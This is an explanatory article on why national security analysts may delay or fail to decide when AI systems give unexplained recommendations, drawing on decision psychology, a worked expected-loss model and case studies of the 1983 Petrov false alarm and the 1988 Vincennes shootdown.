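# Decision paralysis in national security analysts who receive opaque AI recommendations

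## What opaque recommendations and decision paralysis are

Decision paralysis is a failure to decide, or a delay that continues after more thought or checking has stopped being worthwhile. In national security, the concern now is about people who receive a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and cannot find out why the system produced it. These decision-support systems analyse data and offer a finding or suggestion, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to search intercepted communications, pick out objects in drone footage and rank possible targets.

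For example, an analyst on a night shift might be studying a satellite image of a road junction. The software has boxed a vehicle under netting and labelled it a mobile missile launcher, with a score of 0.87 but no reasons. To her, it could just as easily be a fuel truck. Other reporting suggests that the vehicle is about to move, and a commander wants an answer within six minutes. She can pass the identification on, hold it back, or use some of the six minutes to look for evidence that would settle the question.

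*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar scene in which the analysts have more information. They get a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to bystanders.

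Intelligence analysts, operators and commanders make different decisions. The analyst judges whether a finding is credible enough to pass on, and with what caveats. An operator, such as a member of an air-defence crew, judges whether a radar track is hostile and whether to engage it. The commander authorises or refuses the strike. Ministers and senior officials are further from the action. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of the British intelligence community, calls them strategic decision-makers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. It points out that both kinds can make exactly the same mistake, but the stakes differ.

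### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when its users cannot see or follow why it gave an output. Hood (2023), writing for the US National Intelligence University, noted that such "black boxes" can also change their users' decisions. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished opacity caused by deliberate corporate or state secrecy, by users' lack of technical knowledge, and by the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. It is more useful for an analyst to ask what would have to change before she could get a reason for a recommendation.

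Sometimes a recommendation is opaque because of the model itself. A large neural network produces its output through so many numerical weights and connections that nobody can trace the process in terms a person would recognise as reasoning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), following Burrell, describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and human styles of interpretation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that even when a competent engineer could understand a system in principle, they may never manage it, because the model is too big or because its developers retrain it before anyone finishes reviewing it.

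Secrecy can hide the reasons for a recommendation even when the model is simple. The analyst may lack clearance to see the intercept that raised the score, or a contractor may keep its method secret. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes opaque AI used inside a national security apparatus that is already closed to outsiders. It focuses mainly on the legislators, courts and inspectors who oversee that apparatus, but adds that the officials making the decisions cannot fully understand them either.

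Sometimes the information exists but the interface leaves it out. The software may hold a record of which image it used, how old the image was and how badly the model did in testing on vehicles under camouflage netting, while the screen shows only a single number, such as 0.87. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) groups poor interfaces with poor documentation and institutional secrecy as "accidental" opacity, which an organisation could avoid, in contrast to the opacity intrinsic to complex models. The two kinds need different remedies, since a better screen will not make a neural network intelligible, but the analyst cannot tell which problem she has because the number looks the same in either case.

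Testers can still measure an opaque model's reliability by running it on several thousand images for which they have the right answers and counting the misses and false alarms. Hughes and colleagues hold the intelligence body that produces an assessment responsible for evaluating such figures, including accuracy and error rates. These figures become outdated. The same study cites research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as the data they processed in use diverged from their training data.

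An analyst also cannot judge from a known error rate alone whether a particular box on an image is likely to be right. That also depends on the base rate, or how common launchers are among the vehicles examined. In a hypothetical example, a detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of other vehicles. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, then among 1,000 vehicles it will mark 9 of the 10 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be true. If half the vehicles are launchers, about 95 per cent of its alarms will be true, even though its error rates are the same.

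Analysts can sometimes check a recommendation without knowing the reason for it. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose opaque software flags a man as a threat. The staff review the video, see that he has no weapon and take no further action, without learning what caused the error. The harder case for the argument about paralysis is when staff cannot make such a check, or cannot finish it in time.

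### Not following, delaying and not deciding

Hesitation is extra time taken before a decision, whether or not the time improves it, and is easily confused with paralysis. Suppose the analyst has an 85 per cent chance of making the right call now and would have a 90 per cent chance after three minutes with a second image. Suppose also that a call is useful only if it is right and made before the vehicle leaves. If the vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in those three minutes, waiting succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88, and is better than deciding at once. If the chance is 20 per cent, waiting succeeds with probability 0.72, and she should decide at once. The three-minute delay amounts to a mild form of paralysis only in the second case, so an observer cannot identify paralysis from the length of the delay alone.

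Psychologists who study emergencies use a narrower term, decision inertia, for continued and unproductive deliberation between options that all look bad. Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, linked it to failures to act when the possible outcomes seem equally unwelcome. The later *Decision inertia in critical incidents* adds that the deliberation continues even though no more useful information is coming, and can last until the chance to act has gone. People in this state know that the incident will get worse if they do nothing, and that knowledge contributes to their deliberation. Lancaster University's *Why dithering politicians are like donkeys* compares them to Buridan's ass, which in the old paradox dies between hay and water because it cannot choose.

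People can also fail to decide by avoiding the choice. *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003) reviews why people put decisions off, fail to act or settle for the status quo, and treats all three as forms of avoidance. An analyst who has sent her commander nothing after six minutes may have been reconsidering the question repeatedly, or may have turned to something else. The commander receives no answer in either case, but the two problems probably need different remedies.

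Algorithm aversion means rejecting or discounting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. It differs from decision paralysis because a person who rejects the advice has made a decision. The analyst shows algorithm aversion if she knows that the software outperforms unaided analysts on this kind of image but rejects its answer and reports a fuel truck, which she may do in ten seconds.

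Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which a person follows a machine's advice, or its silence, even though other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if she can see a fuel hose in the image but still reports the software's label, "launcher". She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software marked nothing.

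Calibrated reliance lies between these failures. It means following a system as often as its reliability in the situation warrants. The analyst might accept its labels for vehicles on open ground, where it tested well, and look for confirmation when there is netting. Calibrated reliance does not mean accepting 80 per cent of the advice from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. If she did that at random, in a task with two possible answers, she would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of cases, compared with 80 per cent if she accepted everything. She needs to be able to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats that ability, and acting on it, as the core of what it calls appropriate reliance.

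Not following the advice, taking longer and not deciding are three separate behaviours. An analyst can show any one of them without the others, except that someone who never decides has also not followed the advice. Deferral, where the analyst hands the question to a senior colleague, is harder to classify. She has not decided, but her organisation may want her to defer when a case is doubtful.

### What the measurements can show

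In most experiments on machine advice, participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. When the answers are categories, researchers count how often participants change their answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the participant's first answer differs from the machine's, and defines the switch rate as the fraction of those cases in which the participant adopts the machine's answer. For the same cases, it defines over-reliance as the fraction of wrong recommendations that participants switch to, and under-reliance as the fraction of correct recommendations that they don't switch to.

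Where the answer is a number, researchers can compute the weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

An analyst who first counts 40 vehicles at a depot, sees a machine count of 80 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 40 vehicles toward the machine's count, which gives its advice a weight of 0.25. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that such figures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have. Judging that requires knowing whether the advice was good.

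Researchers usually infer algorithm aversion from people's refusal to switch to an algorithm's answer, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked military cadets to identify aircraft and counted every rejection of correct algorithmic advice as aversion. They caution that this measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. It also cannot detect paralysis, because participants who had seen the advice could only confirm or revise their identification, with no way to record that they were unable to decide.

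Response time can indicate hesitation, but by itself it is weak evidence of whether the time was well spent. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer were more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was correct or wrong. Longer deliberation may not have caused the rejections, since hard cases take longer and may also invite more doubt. Accuracy measures whether the person and the machine together got the answer right, but a fall in accuracy could come from too much trust in the machine or too little.

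To detect paralysis, a study needs to penalize lateness, let participants defer or leave the question unanswered, and test whether the extra time improved their answers. If it does none of these, a long response time is evidence only of hesitation.

### Two opposite worries

The case for expecting paralysis is strongest when the stakes are high, time is short and the adversary moves next. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop on a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in which technology and regional experts were offered an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand why it made its recommendations before they could trust it, and they wanted to compare its advice with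 that of the people in the room.

If the system is opaque, decision-makers cannot find out why it made a recommendation. They can keep consulting other sources, but none will supply the missing reason, so they cannot tell when they have checked enough. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI saved. In the extreme case, a government that bought the software to decide faster ends up deciding more slowly than it did before and falls behind its opponent.

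That argument is coherent, and the workshop illustrates it but gives it little support as a prediction. The assistant was hypothetical, the account reports no measurements of time, and competent officials ought to ask how a new adviser reaches its conclusions. Chivvis and Kavanagh allow that a slower process might be worth having if it broke up groupthink or drew attention to neglected options.

The opposite worry is that people will approve recommendations too quickly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear that operators will over-trust systems that combine several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, and so verify less. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* draws on research in which flight crews given automated cues followed the wrong ones more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. Chivvis and Kavanagh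 heard the same worry from an expert who compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

Policy writing mostly stresses this second danger. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, for example, raises concerns about automation bias and people handing their thinking over to software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to two diplomatic texts that call on states to mitigate automation bias: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and a May 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Yet an abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support* reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel, "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias".

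Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest two reasons for the emphasis. AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns, so it is natural to fear misplaced trust. People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If the second reason is correct, harm from delay will attract less notice than harm from a mistaken strike, and rules written with only mistaken strikes in mind may increase the harm from delay. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, for instance, want human operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. That would guard against rubber-stamping, but it would also take time, and the review is worth that time only if the reviewer has something to check the recommendation against.

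## How an unexplained recommendation can delay a decision

An analyst who receives a recommendation without reasons may delay a decision because the recommendation contradicts her own view and she cannot resolve the disagreement, or because she cannot check any part of it. She may also delay because she would have to answer for a decision she cannot justify, or because she expects to regret whatever she does. Psychologists developed these explanations by studying students, shoppers and emergency commanders, almost none of whom had a machine advising them. Applying the explanations to opaque AI is therefore an inference, and some of the original findings are less well supported than their fame suggests.

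### Advice that contradicts the analyst's own view

Suppose the analyst with the satellite image had already taken the vehicle for a fuel truck when the software labelled it a launcher. If the software showed that it had relied on the length of the chassis, she could measure it. With only a score of 0.87, she would have no way to find out which answer is wrong. Radiologists are in the same position when an AI tool marks a spot that they had judged harmless.

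In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people facing this kind of conflict were more likely to seek another option. That effect has no place in classical decision theory, in which a person keeps searching only if she expects the search to be worth more than the best option she already has. In one experiment, participants could choose one of two bets or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from a list they had already studied. Some faced a trade-off between a 65 per cent chance of $15 and a 30 per cent chance of $35. For others, the second bet was a 65 per cent chance of $14, which is worse than the first. A parallel version used student flats that differed in rent and distance from campus. On average, participants asked for another option 64 per cent of the time when they faced a trade-off and 40 per cent of the time when one option was plainly better.

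Participants in both groups could have taken the first bet, so under the classical theory those facing the trade-off had no more cause to search than the others. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue in *Reason-based choice* that the group facing the trade-off lacked a compelling reason for choosing. The same pattern appeared when students imagined a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered one good player, 34 per cent said they would wait to learn more. The share was 46 per cent when there were two good players, but only 24 per cent when the second was an inferior model at full price. Shafir and colleagues mention similar results among expert physicians making hypothetical medical decisions.

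In this analogy, "fuel truck" and "launcher" correspond to the two good players. The analogy is imperfect because the shoppers had to decide what they wanted, whereas the analyst has to work out what is true. More information might settle her question, so her wish for it is easier to defend than theirs.

Bhatia and Mullett (2016) offer a different mechanism. In their model, as Sudeep Bhatia explained to Medical Xpress (2016), a choice is deferred if the person has not made it by a certain time. If evenly matched options take longer to choose between, more of those choices will run out of time without anyone deciding to put them off. An analyst could miss her six-minute deadline just because her own reading and the software's score nearly balanced each other.

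However, forty later replications, with a total of 26,703 participants, cast doubt on the experimental link between conflict and deferral. In *Choice avoidance in managerial accounting decisions*, Sawers describes a situation closer to the analyst's, noting that managers often delay even when a decision tool indicates a preferred option. Sawers proposes that hard trade-offs produce unpleasant feelings, which people escape by not acting. If that is right, a clear recommendation does not remove the conflict by itself.

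### Checks that cannot reach the reason

A colleague usually gives reasons for his advice. If he calls a vehicle in an image a launcher because it has an erector arm at the rear, the analyst can look for the arm and accept or reject that reason. She cannot check an opaque recommendation this way because it comes without reasons. Wood and Rebera write that users of an opaque object-identification system may not know what mistakes it could make, or why, so she may not know where to look either. Independent evidence, such as a second image or a report from the ground, would still help her. If she has none, she may check whatever she can, such as the date of the image.

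Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, showed that seeking missing information can delay a decision and change its outcome. They asked students to imagine being loan officers. One group learned that an otherwise qualified applicant had left a $5,000 debt unpaid for three months, and 71 per cent rejected him. A second group read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and that they could find out which the next day. Most of them should not have needed the answer, since most of the first group rejected the applicant even at the lower figure. Yet 75 per cent waited for it, and most of those who waited approved the loan after learning that the debt was $5,000. Overall, 56 per cent of the second group approved the loan, compared with 29 per cent of the first group, who had the same facts from the start.

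Bastardi and Shafir suggest that people give extra weight to information they had to seek, and that they interpret it by comparing it with what they might have learned instead. A debt of $5,000 looks small to someone who has been wondering whether it was $25,000. Similarly, an analyst who spends four minutes finding out that an image is an hour old rather than a day old may treat its freshness as support for the label "launcher", even though she might have ignored the date if it had been on the screen from the start. The delay would then make her less accurate as well as slower.

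The loan officers were imaginary, and waiting had no consequences for them. Bastardi and Shafir also describe an earlier experiment with real payoffs, in which participants played one-off prisoner's dilemma games, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Most participants defected when they knew their opponent's choice, whether the opponent had cooperated or defected. On more than 80 per cent of the trials where they did not know it, they chose to find out before deciding. People therefore also wait for information that is unlikely to change their decision when real money and an opponent are involved, although a laboratory game is very different from the work of a targeting cell.

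### Answering for a decision without a reason

People may want a reason even when it will not change what they do. Shafir and colleagues describe students who imagined they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, on an offer that expired the day before the results came out. Of those told they had passed, 54 per cent bought the holiday, as did 57 per cent of those told they had failed. When the result was unknown, only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid $5 to postpone the decision until they knew. Students who knew their result could see the trip as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing, while those still waiting had no definite reason to go.

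The analyst may be in a similar position. She might pass the identification on with a caveat regardless of whether the software had responded to the vehicle's shape or to its position near a known launch site. Learning which it was would then not change her decision, but it would give her an explanation to include in her report.

A weak reason can be enough to settle a choice. In an experiment by Paul Slovic, which Shafir and colleagues also describe, participants adjusted two packages of cash and coupons until they found them equally attractive. When they had to choose between the packages a week later, 88 per cent took the one that was better on whichever feature they considered more important, a rule that is easy to explain to someone else. This suggests that a short explanation from the software might end an analyst's deliberation without making her any more likely to be right.

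The analyst also has to satisfy other people. If she follows the software and it is wrong, she cannot say why she believed it. If she overrules it and it is right, she will have to explain to an inquiry why she ignored a score of 0.87. Asking for more evidence is easier to defend than either, at least until the vehicle moves. Bastardi and Shafir similarly argue that choosing without easily available facts can seem indefensible when the decision affects others. About three-quarters of their participants waited when judging a loan or a college application, compared with 56 per cent when choosing a course for themselves. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

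Responsibility does not always slow people down. Alison and colleagues cite research linking expected blame to avoidance, but also research in which members of large teams do less because they feel less responsible for the result. The evidence on rank points towards avoidance. The results of *Avoidant authority*, a study of members of the United States Armed Forces, were consistent with earlier field research in which people with more power made more avoidant decisions.

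### When every option looks bad

People sometimes avoid decisions for reasons other than confusion about the facts. Christopher Anderson's review, *The psychology of doing nothing*, describes a tendency to defer choices, keep the status quo, prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, and pass up an opportunity after missing a more attractive one. Anderson attributes these habits partly to a reasonable weighing of costs and benefits, and partly to expected regret and the difficulty of selecting an option. On this account, an analyst who didn't report a launcher leaving its shelter might be less willing to report it once it was on the road and harder to hit.

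Researchers who study soldiers and emergency crews call choices between harmful options "least-worst" decisions. In *Choice and Consequence*, Shortland, Alison and colleagues write that people in critical incidents face uncertainty, complexity, time pressure and accountability all at once. For *Decision inertia*, Alison and colleagues observed a training exercise with 194 police officers, firefighters, soldiers, officials and other responders from 14 agencies. The responders spent two days managing a simulated disaster in which two aircraft crashed above a city, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. The agencies worked in separate rooms and communicated by logged messages that the researchers could count.

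Five outside experts identified six issues that the agencies needed to discuss with one another. Alison and colleagues had predicted that agencies would communicate less with one another about an issue when it had no deadline, involved more than two agencies and lacked a clear goal from senior commanders. Two issues, coordinating resources and sorting casualties, met all three conditions. Only 19 and 42 per cent of the messages about them went between agencies, and participants mostly used their messages to seek information about their own side. For the other four issues, the share was between 50 and 78 per cent. It was highest for handing control from the police to the local authority, which also had no deadline but involved only two agencies and had a clear goal.

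The results fit the prediction, but six issues are too few to establish it. The correlation between the number of obstacles and the number of messages between agencies was −0.54, far from statistically significant (p = 0.27). Alison and colleagues also inferred inertia from the content of the messages and did not time the decisions. They acknowledge that the messaging system may have encouraged participants to ask questions.

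In *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2015) concluded that time pressure helps when more than two agencies are involved. That conclusion rests on comparing two issues that had a deadline with two that did not. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* reports that some studies of everyday decisions found that time pressure reduces deferral, while others found that it increases it. A deadline might lead an analyst to stop deliberating and decide, or she might run out of time before deciding.

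Interviews give a better sense of what such deliberation is like. In *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison asked 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, each with at least 15 years' service, to recall a difficult decision with serious consequences that would have been hard to reverse. The commanders' aims of saving lives and preventing harm, including harm to their own crews, could conflict. They considered what might go wrong if they sent people in, and then what might go wrong if they didn't. They also said that experience and their "responsibility as a commander" gave them the confidence to act, which is further evidence that answerability can encourage action as well as delay it. The commanders had volunteered and were relying on memory, so the interviews cannot show how common inertia is.

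Nicola Power's doctoral thesis, *Cognition in crisis*, combined interviews with a simulation and found that uncertainty seemed to produce inertia by leading people to expect harm both from acting and from not acting. If so, opacity alone should not be enough to delay a decision. An unexplained suggestion about which report to read first might puzzle an analyst without delaying her for long, but an unexplained identification that could lead to a strike might delay her longer because she could expect harm whether or not she acted on it.

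Some of what looks like indecision is time spent understanding the problem. In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, 398 participants were timed as they worked through least-worst scenarios. On average, they took 25 seconds to say they were ready to decide, another 5 seconds to choose and about 1 second to commit to the choice. Most of the time therefore went on understanding the situation, although the slowest choice took 106 seconds. *Police Perfection* reviews evidence that people who look for the best possible option procrastinate more than those who settle for a good enough one. They will probably find it particularly hard to stop deliberating over an opaque recommendation, because they can always imagine a better justification for following or rejecting it.

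### Why AI might slow a crisis

Defence officials usually present AI as a way to speed decisions up. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2023 that it could help commanders decide faster and better. Chivvis and Kavanagh reply that AI systems also generate more material, which officials have to weigh, combine with other sources and authenticate. In their Taiwan workshop, the group had to assess the imaginary assistant's advice in addition to everyone else's.

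Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect AI used by others to cause delay. Their scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials discounted the video, they would still have to deal with a public that believed it. The experts also struggled to interpret Chinese moves when they could not tell whether a person or an AI system had chosen them.

Officials would face much of this delay even if the assistant fully explained its recommendations, because they would still have to read extra material, identify fake videos and guess at an adversary's intentions. A slow decision in a real crisis would therefore be poor evidence that opacity caused the delay.

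Chivvis and Kavanagh think delay does most harm if the United States loses the initiative as a result. Delay can help if the assistant argues against the favoured plan, or proposes alternatives to a group that has fixed on the first option it heard or the latest information it received. The assistant's opacity matters less here, because officials can judge a neglected option on its merits without knowing how the software produced it. They cannot do the same with an unexplained claim that a particular vehicle is a launcher. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think prior experience with a system could be decisive, because officials who already know where it works well can use it quickly when time is short.

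### When checking is worth the delay

Whether a delay is a mistake depends on what the analyst can achieve by waiting. The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Software screens drone footage of a convoy's route for rocket launchers hidden in parked vehicles. Two vehicles in every hundred contain one. The software detects 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless vehicles. The probability that an alert is true is then

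$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27$$

The other 73 per cent of alerts are false.

Suppose missing a real launcher is a loss of 100, acting against a harmless vehicle is a loss of 40, and making the right decision at once is no loss. If the analyst stops to check, the convoy halts within range of the vehicle. This adds a loss of 20 if the launcher is real, whatever she does afterwards, and nothing if it is not. She makes the right decision if the check is conclusive. Otherwise, she knows no more than before and ignores the alert, because that has a slightly lower expected loss than acting on it.

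| What the analyst does | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.73 × 40 | 29.2 |
| Ignores the alert | 0.27 × 100 | 27.0 |
| Makes a check that settles the matter 80% of the time | 0.27 × 20 + 0.20 × 27 | 10.8 |
| Makes a check that settles the matter 10% of the time | 0.27 × 20 + 0.90 × 27 | 29.7 |

The good check cuts her losses by more than half, so she would be wrong to hurry, but the poor check is worse than either immediate decision. With these losses, a check is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of settling the matter. Opacity can reduce the chance below that threshold by removing the quickest checks, such as looking at the feature the software responded to.

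Suppose that the poor check fails and she tries another just like it. Her average loss rises to 32.1 with two attempts and 34.3 with three. If she keeps checking until a check settles the question, she loses 54 on average, twice as much as if she had ignored the alert. Decision paralysis in its simplest form is continuing to check when the checks add more to the expected loss than they save. She may find it hard to recognise because each new check adds the same loss as the last one and has the same small chance of settling the question.

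Acting and ignoring differ here by only 2.2 points. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) notes that people are especially likely to defer when options are close in attractiveness. In the model, closeness is a good reason for the analyst to run a check that works, because the answer is most valuable when she would otherwise have almost no basis for choosing. If no such check exists, closeness is a reason to decide without delay, since she loses little on average by picking the slightly worse option.

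When she cannot check an alert, she therefore has reason to decide based on the system's track record. With these losses, she should act whenever the chance of a real launcher exceeds 40/140, or about 29 per cent. On a road where three vehicles in a hundred conceal launchers, the same software's alerts would be correct about 36 per cent of the time. She would then lose 25.7 on average by acting and 35.8 by ignoring the alert, so she should act. To work this out, she needs to know the error rates and the base rate, but not the software's reasons. Her commander could set the rule before the convoy leaves.

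The rates are hard to know. If the false-alarm rate were 4 per cent instead of 5, about 31 per cent of alerts would be true, and acting on an alert would become a better decision than ignoring it. Tests on last year's vehicles may not be precise enough for the analyst to know which decision is better. She can't resolve that uncertainty in six minutes, so it is mainly a reason for her organisation to test the software more often.

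In the model, a check also either settles the question or adds nothing, but real evidence often just shifts the odds. A second image that is twice as likely if the vehicle contains a launcher as if it does not would raise the chance of a launcher from 27 to about 42 per cent, which is enough to justify acting without certainty. An analyst may also have outside evidence from the start, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false.

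Whether a check is worth making also depends on the harm caused by delay. If halting the convoy did harm only in cases where the analyst went on to act, the loss with the poor check would be about 24.8, and the check would be worth making. The model includes losses to the convoy but not to the analyst. If her superiors would blame her for a false alarm but never for a late report, each further check protects her even when it endangers the convoy, and teaching her about base rates would not change that.

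## Missile warnings and air defence in 1983, 1988 and 2003

Air-defence crews had to judge computer-processed warnings, often within minutes, long before armed forces used machine learning. In 1983 a Soviet officer dismissed a false report of American missiles. In 1988 the crew of a US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Everyone involved reached a decision, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about paralysis. They show what the crews could check and whether waiting helped them.

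### Petrov and the satellite warning, 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) says that the satellites signalled five American missiles, one after another. Petrov rang his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He later told the Russian news agency TASS that he had made the call after two minutes, a figure based on his own memory.

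Petrov could not see why the computer had classified the satellite signals as launches, but he could compare the warning with what he already knew. His training had led him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and the five reported made little sense as an opening strike. He also had no confirmation from radar. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article hostile to his reputation, points out that he gave different accounts of the soldiers who watched the monitors. In some interviews he said their failure to confirm a launch helped him decide, and in others he said he was forbidden to use their information.

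The same article quotes Vasily Lata, a retired general, who said that the satellite system had only just entered service and was still on trial, and that the officers on duty had no experience with it. If so, Petrov had good reason to doubt the system even without any insight into its software.

Petrov's part in preventing a war was probably smaller than the legend suggests. The nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig, writing on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), accepts Petrov's account and praises his judgement, but notes that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. At least three more command centres would have assessed this one before anyone acted on it. Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons exploded on their territory, and that the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command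 to make the forces ready to retaliate. He adds that nobody knows, and Petrov didn't know, what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

The alarm was passed on without Petrov's confirmation, so a few minutes of delay at his desk would probably have done little harm. His superiors could also check the warning against radar. Podvig blames the algorithm for the false alarm and cites a semi-official Russian history in which the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. The designers had taken pride in leaving the assessment to computers, so it took some courage for a duty officer to contradict the system.

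### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The evidence for the second incident is much better, because the ship recorded its own data. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that could track many aircraft at once. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

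The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two senior officers who reviewed it. Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The table gives the main events in local time, with ranges in nautical miles.

| Time | Aircraft's position on the tapes | What the crew did |
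|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy", although it is transmitting a civilian code |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military code and a "possible F-14", an Iranian fighter |
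| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | One man calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

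The captain, Will Rogers, had learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For most of that time, Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to bring another to bear threw books and equipment onto the control-room floor.

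Several checks failed. The flight was on the airline schedule but had left 27 minutes late. The pilots did not answer the warnings, probably because they were busy with take-off and air traffic control and were not listening to the distress frequency. The radar could not show the aircraft's size, and no friendly plane was close enough to look at it.

The military code almost certainly came from another aircraft. When the supervisor selected the airliner on his screen, his interrogation device kept monitoring the area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have allowed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground to reach the ship. The main Aegis computers, which matched codes to particular tracks, recorded only a civilian code for Flight 655.

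The crew could have checked the altitude in a moment. The large displays in front of the captain did not show it, but the smaller console screens did, including the one in front of his chief air-defence adviser. The adviser relied instead on a petty officer who called out, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was diving towards them. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he believed to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which, once convinced that he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously distorted information that did not fit.

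Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that range, his adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited because his crew had detected no radar emissions from a fighter. Fogarty took the delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious a mistake would be. In the next minute and a half or so, the main new information Rogers received was the false report that the aircraft was diving. Waiting can make a decision worse if the next report is less reliable than the information already available.

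The reviewers disagreed about how much that report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and wanted to censure the adviser for not verifying it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him and ignoring warnings. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. Fogarty found no negligence by US personnel and pointed to stress and lack of time. All three served in the armed forces that had shot down the airliner, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

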